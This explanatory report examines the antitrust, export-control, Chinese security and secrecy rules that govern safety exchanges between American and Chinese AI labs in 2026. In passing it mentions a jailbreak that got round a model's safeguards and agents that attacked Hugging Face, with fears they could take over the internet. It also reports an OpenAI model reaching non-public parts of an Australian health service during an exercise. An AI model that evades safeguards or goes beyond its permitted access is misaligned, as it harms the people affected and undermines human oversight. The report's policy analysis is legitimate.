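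Companies had similar worries about cybersecurity a decade earlier. In 2014 the two agencies found that some were reluctant to tell competitors about cyber threats because lawyers had warned them about antitrust. That April, the agencies said antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". But their statement could not stop a customer or a state from suing.

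Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats or defences for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. The Act does not permit price-fixing or exchanges of "information regarding future competitive planning". According to Just Security, it may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made the law far clearer.

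An AI company could argue that the Act already protects some of its warnings, such as one about a jailbreak that helps hackers, which looks much like a cyber threat. That argument is harder to make for a finding that a model can provide too much information about nerve agents. Felstead sees some merit in reading the Act broadly, but thinks Congress should add an explicit exemption for AI.

Other existing options are too narrow or too slow. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a proposed collaboration, but this often takes months, and an engineer who finds a serious flaw needs an answer sooner.

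### The July 2026 bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The sponsors came from both parties, and they followed the approach of the 2015 law. Companies would have a defence against antitrust claims when they shared information, helped each other or coordinated delays to deal with any of six risks:

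- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran weaponising or stealing AI, including by distillation, in a way that significantly threatens national security
- AI that helps someone carry out cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction, including radiological ones
- some grave threats to essential systems such as infrastructure the country depends on
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off
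- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the risks above
- weak security that creates one of those risks, or that lets in intruders directed by one of the four countries

The bill would help a lab that wanted to warn competitors about a nerve-agent capability. It could also protect a coordinated slowdown if the companies notified the Justice Department before acting. It would cover discussion of a launch date only if the companies needed that discussion to deal with a listed risk. A training method that doubled a model's performance would not qualify merely because it changed who was ahead.

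Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of addressing a covered risk. They would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what they learned. The exclusive-purpose requirement may be hard to meet. If OpenAI and Anthropic jointly delayed new models to stop Chinese labs from copying them, they would be protecting their sales as well as national security, and a plaintiff would surely emphasise the commercial benefit.

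The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop conduct that was reasonably likely to make a covered risk worse, even if the companies had acted in good faith. A Just Security article concludes that these conditions make abuse "highly unlikely", but its authors are not neutral, since they had developed their own proposal and advised the sponsors' offices.

Congress had not passed an exemption by mid-September, according to the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against four AI companies. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

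### Amodei's request

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to have outsiders confirm that they had, but he did not want them to stop training models.

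Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei called some forms of coordination in the second "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. In the third, he left dealing with China to governments and did not suggest that Anthropic approach DeepSeek itself.

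He also asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Governments would only have to permit the conversations, not take part in them, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, according to the blogger Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. But President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy" on 14 September, as Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right*.

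That same day Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and triple damages. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies paid subscribers as the people who might have lost out.

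The plaintiffs argue that the companies made the agreement "in public". They say Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' replies were the acceptance. They treat his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on press reports and public statements, and cite no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes.

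A public agreement can still be illegal. In 1939 the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors without direct proof that they had agreed with each other. They had all received the same letter from a cinema chain, could see that the others had received it, and largely did as it asked. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers. Its chief executive had used a conference call with investors to invite a competitor to end a price war. The plaintiffs in Buist have to prove an agreement, but the FTC did not need to show that the competitor had accepted, because it relied on a different statute.

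Plaintiffs could have difficulty showing that the companies agreed to slow down. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to plead facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, because competitors often behave alike without making one. Altman's clearest promise was to let evaluators in, which does not by itself delay a product or make it worse. His statement that the industry needs to pace itself might only be an opinion he shares with Amodei. Lehane's remark is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, since it confirms weeks of private contact, but the three companies may have been discussing common tests rather than a slowdown.

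Amodei's request for a waiver is weaker evidence of guilt than the plaintiffs suggest. A careful company would ask before acting, and courts generally protect companies that petition the government to change the law. The plaintiffs must also show that customers received less than they would have without an agreement, and nobody can directly observe the model that OpenAI would otherwise have released.

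They do not claim that the companies made up the safety concerns. If a court condemned the alleged agreement outright, even sincere concern about safety would be no defence.

The court does not appear to have ruled on any of this yet. Even if the companies win, their lawyers now have a reason to discourage frank public statements, because the plaintiffs built their case from them. A lawyer might also advise against asking for permission, now that opponents have used such a request as evidence.

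Later that month Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with six AI companies, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Presidential approval may make federal enforcers less likely to object, but it does not in itself stop a private lawsuit. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved.

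A law requiring companies to slow down would protect them much better, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation along these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law would also bind labs that did not want to join an agreement.

### Is antitrust an excuse?

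Some critics think companies exaggerate the legal problem. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Trent writes that talk of pacing the frontier "functions like a moat", meaning it protects the leading companies from competition.

The companies' behaviour partly supports the critics. They exchange jailbreaks through the Forum, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and OpenAI worked with two competitors for weeks without an exemption. Felstead, who wants clearer rules, accepts that most safety collaborations might survive a legal challenge. Just Security presumes that current law permits some sharing about AI security, and acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also keep companies apart.

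But it also reports that employees of leading developers often say in off-the-record meetings that company lawyers are a central reason they don't collaborate more. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI predicted that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would be unlikely to let ordinary employees communicate much with competitors. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress much the same about distillation. Most of these accounts come from people who want the law to change or from companies that would benefit if it did, so they may be selective. Still, lawyers have a reason to be cautious, because they can easily be blamed for approving a call that leads to a lawsuit, while an accident is hard to trace to a call that never took place.

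Both accounts could be true of different people. A chief executive who wants to talk to a competitor can have lawyers spend weeks preparing the conversation. An engineer with an urgent warning may not have that time, and is more likely to have the technical details the competitor needs. Clearer rules would help show how much of the silence was due to antitrust law. If Congress passed the bill and engineers at competing labs still rarely spoke to each other, it would be harder for their lawyers to blame antitrust law.

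### If the other lab is Chinese

The Sherman Act also covers trade with foreign nations. Under a 1982 law, it generally applies to conduct abroad that has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American commerce. Chinese models compete for American customers such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen. If OpenAI and Alibaba agreed to hold back their next models, an American court could probably apply the Act even if they had made the deal in Singapore. A jailbreak warning between the two should be about as safe under antitrust law as one between two American companies.

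American antitrust law would generally let OpenAI tell Alibaba, truthfully, that it had paused. OpenAI would risk breaking the law if it offered to stay paused for as long as Alibaba did the same. Alibaba would want that kind of assurance, because a pause that OpenAI could end the next morning would do little to calm anyone.

A Chinese company might have a defence that its American partner lacks. American buyers of vitamin C sued Chinese manufacturers for fixing prices and won a judgment of about $147 million. The manufacturers argued that Chinese law had required them to coordinate, and in 2021 a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed out of respect for China's legal system. If Beijing ordered DeepSeek to slow down, DeepSeek could try the same argument, but OpenAI could not use that order to excuse a promise it had made voluntarily.

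The July 2026 bill might not protect talks with a Chinese lab. A warning about biological weapons would fit the bill's list of covered risks, whoever received it. But Just Security presents the bill as a way for American companies to work together, partly against China, and does not discuss Chinese partners. If an American lab described a security flaw to DeepSeek in enough detail to be useful, the Justice Department might argue that the lab had increased the risk of theft by China. The lab would have a stronger case if it sent only a test for the flaw, without explaining how to exploit it.

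An American waiver would not protect anyone from other countries' laws. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions from EU competition law in 2004, so companies must judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. Constantin notes that the Commission has since written only one soft safe harbour for standards agreed by competitors, and it covers sustainability. A soft safe harbour gives some assurance to companies that stay within set limits. European courts are also strict about private exchanges. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone companies, the EU's highest court held that even a single meeting between competitors could be enough for a finding of illegal coordination.

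China's Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output or to restrict the development of new technology or products. An AI pause would fit the second ban almost exactly. The law exempts some agreements that improve technology, set common standards or serve the public interest, but the companies generally have to show that consumers will share the benefits and that competition will not be severely restricted. The law also covers agreements made abroad if they restrict competition in China, so Alibaba and OpenAI could not avoid it by meeting in California. Alibaba would probably want Beijing's approval before making any such agreement.

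## What do export controls and secrecy rules forbid?

US export rules let an American researcher share published work with a Chinese colleague, and they probably don't cover a bare statement such as "our new model is far better than our last one". They do cover unpublished technical details, which the colleague might need before believing the statement. Chinese law is stricter about software flaws and state secrets, and companies in both countries also keep secrets on their own initiative.

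### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which govern most American goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Weapons and nuclear technology have their own, tougher rules. The regulations cover "technology", which roughly means information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, these controls generally don't cover information outside that definition. An engineer who tells a Chinese counterpart that her lab has paused a training run probably hasn't exported technology, because she hasn't explained how to make anything.

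However, people can export technology without sending anything abroad. Describing it to a foreigner, aloud or in writing, counts as an export, and so does letting them inspect equipment or source code closely enough to learn how it works. Inside the United States, this is a deemed export to the foreigner's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Google engineer in California who explained a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague would legally have exported it to China. It wouldn't be an export if the colleague had a green card because, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*, the rule doesn't apply to permanent residents or naturalised citizens of the United States.

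Deliberate violations of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. In 2009 a court sentenced John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, to four years, partly for letting a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work on drone research for the US Air Force. Prosecutors charged him under the stricter arms-export law, but the case also drew the attention of professors in other fields.

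Scientists can still talk because the regulations exclude most of what they publish. Under the current text of eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology falls outside the rules once anyone can get it without restriction, for instance from a library, a website or an open conference. An author may also send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers and conference organisers, or to researchers doing fundamental research, as long as she intends it to become public if accepted.

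Export controls have a separate exclusion for fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Work that researchers intend to publish qualifies even if every journal rejects it, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. But the government-funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) warns its staff that they lose the exclusion if they let a sponsor approve their papers or accept limits on which nationalities may join the team. A company also loses the exclusion when it decides to keep a result secret.

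Courts have discouraged the government from controlling more speech than this. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the licensing scheme violated his freedom of speech. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did.

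Export restrictions can also depend on who receives the information. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. Americans need a licence to send most of the Chinese organisations on the list anything that the regulations cover, however ordinary. BIS added Huawei and the AI company SenseTime in 2019, Zhipu in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of AI that March. The list restricts only technology that the regulations cover, so people from Zhipu and the academy can still attend the scientists' dialogues, and Americans can discuss published papers with them.

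### A test, a method and a model

Suppose an American lab has written a test for whether a model is hiding its abilities, and plans to present it at a conference. The lab could send the draft to a Tsinghua professor who studies the same problem, or even to a Zhipu engineer who is reviewing papers for the conference. If the lab was nervous, it could post the test online first and then discuss it with anyone.

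Bucknall and colleagues warn that rivals who jointly test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers could leak information that matters to national security. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because the US government interprets the Atomic Energy Act as making information about their design secret from the moment it exists, even if a private company produced it. A lab whose model could design a warhead might be able to say that the model had failed a safety test, but it could not show a Chinese lab the model's answers.

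Bucknall and colleagues think that methods for verifying claims about AI, and shared protocols, may be better subjects for rivals to work on together. Export rules already exempt some of this work. Engineers may share ordinary unpublished technology, even with a company on the Entity List, if they are developing a standard they mean to publish. BIS created this exemption after American engineers held back in standards meetings because Huawei was taking part. A common scale for rating jailbreaks would probably qualify, and an agreed test for deception might too.

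If the lab discovered a way to double its models' performance and kept it secret, the method would be unpublished technology and the regulations would apply. But it probably wouldn't appear on the Commerce Control List, where BIS names the items it considers sensitive, such as advanced chips. Items that are covered by the regulations but not on that list are classified as EAR99, and Americans can usually send EAR99 technology to China without a licence. So the lab could probably explain its method to the Tsinghua professor, unless it knew that he was working for, say, Chinese military intelligence. It would need a licence to explain the method to Zhipu.

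This result is surprisingly permissive given US concern about keeping its lead in AI. It may not matter much in practice, because the lab's executives are unlikely to want to give the method away. If they did, BIS could send the company a letter requiring a licence.

Model weights were on the control list for a few months. In January 2025, during its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations but exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. In August 2026, the official text of the regulations still included a clause on weights produced abroad.

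The government is not currently enforcing any list entry for weights, but sending them can still require a licence. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. If OpenAI sent Zhipu a private copy of an unreleased model, it would need a licence. If OpenAI posted the weights online for everyone, including Zhipu, it normally would not need one, because the weights would then be published.

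The law often restricts a confidential conversation more than a public announcement of the same information, which is a problem for anyone who wants to build a private channel. A lab with an urgent technical warning for a listed Chinese company might find it legally simplest to publish the warning, but criminals could then read it too.

### The 18 days

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use them and had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it switched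 off both models for everyone.

The government was worried about a jailbreak. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly shown officials how to get round Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Officials and companies had no agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was, and one person familiar with the dispute told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that having one might have prevented the controls.

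The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered nearly all foreigners. A Canadian safety researcher on a work visa at Anthropic lost access, as did everyone in Beijing. Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on foreign staff could keep away some of the people a company needs to fix a security problem.

It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. In 2016 BIS wrote that potential access to technology was not in itself a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although an expert can sometimes work backwards from it. Commerce could reply that distillers also work backwards from a model's answers, on an enormous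 scale. But in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick during the negotiations. Late in June the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Their foreign employees could use it too, according to a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Lutnick said the government had used the time to make sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

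During those 18 days Anthropic would have needed a licence to demonstrate Fable to a Chinese scientist. The order applied to the models, so an engineer could presumably still have described the models' test results. BIS can send these letters confidentially. Anthropic announced its letter the same evening, but another company might stop answering questions, and a Chinese colleague could easily mistake that silence for a sign of a breakthrough.

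### Reviewers from Huawei

Organisations sometimes shut people out when the rules don't require it. In May 2019, days after Huawei went on the Entity List, the IEEE, an American-based engineering association with members around the world, told its journal editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers. It feared that showing them an unpublished paper might be an illegal export.

The ban angered Chinese scientists. Haixia Zhang of Peking University resigned from the editorial boards of IEEE journals, and the China Computer Federation suspended its cooperation with part of the IEEE. The IEEE asked the Commerce Department for clarification and lifted the ban within a week. Since 2016, the regulations had expressly excluded manuscripts that authors send to foreign reviewers in the hope of publication, so the IEEE's lawyers had a good argument from the start against barring Huawei's reviewers.

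The AI conference NeurIPS had a similar dispute in March 2026. Its handbook directed authors to a US government sanctions tool that covered far more organisations than the law required the conference to exclude. Chinese scientific associations protested and urged researchers to stay away. The organisers apologised within days, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, and narrowed the rule.

Both organisations corrected themselves quickly under pressure from thousands of angry members and authors. But an engineer who decides not to answer a Chinese colleague's email provokes no protest and may never learn that replying would have been legal. Bucknall and colleagues note that universities may ask researchers to check their collaborators against sanctions lists and to consult the Commerce Control List. A busy scientist could reasonably decide to work with someone in Toronto instead. Suspicion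 can do more damage than written rules, and in 1999 it ended the exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories.

### What a Chinese engineer must report

In July 2021 three Chinese government bodies issued rules on security flaws in software and hardware. Since that September, companies have had to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The rules also forbid anyone from sharing information about an undisclosed flaw with a foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker.

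Alibaba Cloud's experience soon showed how risky it was not to tell the ministry. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, one of the company's security engineers, reported a flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it. Log4j is a free program that a vast number of websites and applications use to keep records. An attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a particular line of text. Security researchers are normally supposed to report flaws to a program's maintainer, as Chen did.

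The flaw became public about two weeks later, and attackers began exploiting it worldwide. The ministry said it had learned of the flaw from another organisation on 9 December. Chinese newspapers then reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it.

The rules allowed Chen to tell Apache, since Apache maintained the product. The ministry objected to being left out rather than to foreigners finding out. Still, a Chinese engineer who followed the case would probably tell the ministry first next time, and perhaps let it decide when foreigners should hear. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued in 2023 that flaws reported to the ministry also reach bodies connected to China's intelligence services, which could use them for hacking before anyone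 fixes them.

These rules would make an exchange between AI labs lopsided. An engineer at Zhipu who found a security hole in OpenAI's software could lawfully warn OpenAI. But if he found one in Zhipu's own software, the company would have to tell the ministry within two days, and he could not tell OpenAI until the flaw was public. It is less clear whether the rules cover a jailbreak, which exploits a model's behaviour and may not involve a mistake in the code.

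An American who finds a flaw in a Chinese product has no general duty to tell the US government first. US controls on hacking tools also exempt reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it. But she might still need a licence to send unpublished technical details to a company on the Entity List.

China's law on state secrets covers science and technology, and secrecy officials decide unclear cases. A revision in force since May 2024 added "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if they leaked. People whose jobs give them access to state secrets need approval to travel abroad, even for some time after they leave those jobs. Many engineers at private AI companies probably don't hold such jobs, but they can't be sure how an official would later judge a conversation with an American. China also keeps a list of technologies that companies need permission to export, and in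 2020 the government added recommendation algorithms and some AI technologies for handling speech and text.

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, because they feared that the travellers might give away secrets or that the US government might detain one of them as a bargaining chip. According to the newspaper, people who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. The Information reported the following month that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports.

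These reports rely largely on unnamed people. Huawei and Ant Group both sent staff to the Singapore conference in May 2026, so the limits are not total. But they may help explain why nobody from DeepSeek has signed anything at the scientists' dialogues.

### Secrets that belong to the company

An employee often can't share information even when both governments would allow it. Staff at frontier companies normally sign confidentiality agreements, and a company can sue an engineer who reveals its training methods to anyone outside it. An engineer who takes a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can go to prison for up to 15 years under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996.

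In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. An engineer who showed a Chinese friend an internal document to reassure Beijing about American intentions would have a very different motive, but would know that prosecutors could still bring charges.

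Whistleblower laws offer little help to an engineer who wants to warn a scientist in a rival nation. Federal law lets someone reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. A California law passed in 2025 protects certain employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Neither would protect an engineer who warned a friend at Tsinghua.

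The company can give permission to share its own secrets, which is a good reason to include senior executives in a private channel, or at least engineers who have their written approval. The export rules would still apply, because the company can't waive them.

Publicly traded companies also worry about securities law. Alphabet and Alibaba are listed on American stock exchanges, and Anthropic joined them in November 2026. A breakthrough can move share prices sharply, as DeepSeek's release of R1 showed. If a company privately gives certain people information that matters to investors, an American rule called Regulation FD requires it to tell the public too.

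The rule covers only people such as analysts, fund managers and shareholders who might trade on the news, so a Chinese computer scientist with no shares in the company would normally fall outside it. Foreign companies such as Alibaba are exempt. The rule also lets a company share news with anyone who agrees to keep it confidential, but a Chinese scientist who must brief officials after a trip could not honestly agree to that. If the scientist or an official they briefed then bought shares, the company would also have to worry about insider trading laws.

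### Who heard about the code-breaking?

In 2026 two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were each testing unreleased models when their researchers discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. Beijing would badly have wanted to know about them. The companies confirmed the findings on 5 December in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They had promptly told the US government and then consulted it about "what to disclose and when". They withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

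VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had been discussing the findings privately with the Trump administration since the summer. They had not broken widely used encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The administration asked the companies to pause the research. One of its fears was that China might steal the results.

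The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that two unnamed people told Reuters all three companies had paused work. Anthropic's had been on hold since October, according to one of them, and Google's had come to a near standstill in November. The joint statement does not mention a pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Sam Altman of OpenAI sounded more accommodating on a podcast, saying the government was right to claim the decision about "who sees what when".

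The NSA is considering stricter rules, according to Reuters. AI researchers might need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency might require a first look at any significant finding. An American mathematician would then be in much the same position as a Chinese engineer who discovers a flaw in his company's software. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be compulsory or how the government would enforce them.

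Washington has fewer legal tools here than the pause might suggest. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Since the 1980s, its policy has been to use classification when it needs to restrict federally funded basic research at universities, as UIDP's *Contract Accord 7* explains. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, can fund their own cryptography research. They could probably publish a mathematical paper about the weaknesses without an export licence. Explaining the same unpublished mathematics privately to a Chinese laboratory would be riskier, because the Commerce Control List includes tools for breaking encryption and the know-how to develop them. An informal request still kept the methods unpublished, perhaps because the companies had seen the government switch off Fable and had good reason to stay on friendly terms with it.

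The NSA gave the first public warning on 2 December, when it urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. No one has reported an earlier private warning to Chinese scientists. The public warning was useful in both countries because Chinese banks can also replace vulnerable encryption, and the companies said the new American standards did not share the weaknesses.

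It was less likely to calm the Chinese government. Anthropic and OpenAI said there was no immediate threat to the public, but without their methods nobody in Beijing could judge how close the companies were to a working attack. Chinese officials would also notice that the NSA, America's main code-breaking agency, had known about the weaknesses for months. They might reasonably wonder whether it was already using them to read Chinese messages. An OpenAI researcher could not have ruled that out, because she wouldn't know what the NSA had done with the findings.

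To warn a Chinese colleague in October, she would have had to defy her employer and the NSA, and possibly break export law. Cryptography is an unusual case because governments have long guarded it. But VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If that is right, officials may often hear about an American breakthrough before any foreign scientist could, and they will have a say in what the lab tells the rest of the world.

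The table shows how these rules would affect messages between an American and a Chinese lab. It leaves out antitrust law, which mostly restricts promises and commercial plans. "Permission" in the last column means an employee would have to ask the company first.

| Message | Under US export rules, from an American | Under Chinese state rules, from a Chinese sender | Under company secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
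| Published paper or open weights | Free | Free | Free |
| Draft of a safety test meant for publication | Free to reviewers and fellow researchers | Usually free, unless it contains state secrets | Permission |
| "We have made a breakthrough", with no technical details | Probably free | Permission if officials might consider it secret | Permission |
| Security flaw in the recipient's product | Usually free, but may need a licence for a recipient on the Entity List | Free, but the ministry may expect to hear too | Permission |
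| Undisclosed flaw in the sender's product | May need a licence, depending on the details and the recipient | Closed until the flaw is public | Permission |
| Trial of an unreleased model over the internet | Probably free, unless BIS has sent a letter like Anthropic's | Unclear | Permission |
| Secret training method or private copy of weights | Needs a licence for a recipient on the Entity List, usually not for others | May need an export licence, closed if a state secret | Closed in practice |
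| Unpublished way to break encryption | Probably needs a licence | Probably closed | Closed in practice |
| Classified information or state secrets | Closed | Closed | Closed |

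## How could a private channel between rivals be made to work?

The rules allow some messages between American and Chinese labs, but nobody has built a regular way to send them. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an official line for AI incidents, but in late November it was still mostly a plan. It was also not meant for breakthroughs, so a private channel could be useful alongside it. Rivals would be more likely to believe the messages if the senders knew the answers, outsiders could check them, and both governments had given permission before a crisis began.

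### The official line

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the American proposal on 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent wanted a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). An analysis from Fudan University found the arrangement practical because trade negotiators meet often and regularly. But few of them know much about AI models, and a quarrel over chips could interrupt the AI talks too.

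At the end of Xi's visit that week, the two governments agreed to create the line. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House wrote of "SI incidents", short for Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI incidents". Washington expected more talks by November, and Beijing expected them in November. These differences hardly matter, but neither government publicly explained what would count as an incident.

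A near miss from that spring shows why a definition matters. During the war with Iran, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were gathering to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?") takes the story from CNN, which had four sources, and adds that the Pentagon would not comment. Beijing would surely have wanted to hear about this mistake, but American officials would have had to volunteer an embarrassing error that they had caught in time. According to Huxiu, the two sides still disagreed about who decides what counts as a serious threat, and China did not want the United States to decide alone.

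On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments still had not said who would staff the line, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that the negotiators had run short of time in September and left the details for November, including deadlines for sending an alert and what should happen if a country failed to send one.

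Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump opposed global rules for AI, and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident line. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate AI talks due that month. On 24 November Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described them as set for November, and neither government appears to have announced a session since.

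Even a well-defined channel needs people who can use it. Asia Society argues that the presidents' support "produces a channel rather than a process" if the agencies involved cannot test models or set thresholds.

### What could private contacts add?

In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient records. If an American model did this to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would immediately want to know whether someone had ordered it. A Treasury official could read out a prepared denial, but an engineer who knew the system could explain which test the model had been taking and what the logs showed. A Chinese engineer could then judge whether the explanation made sense.

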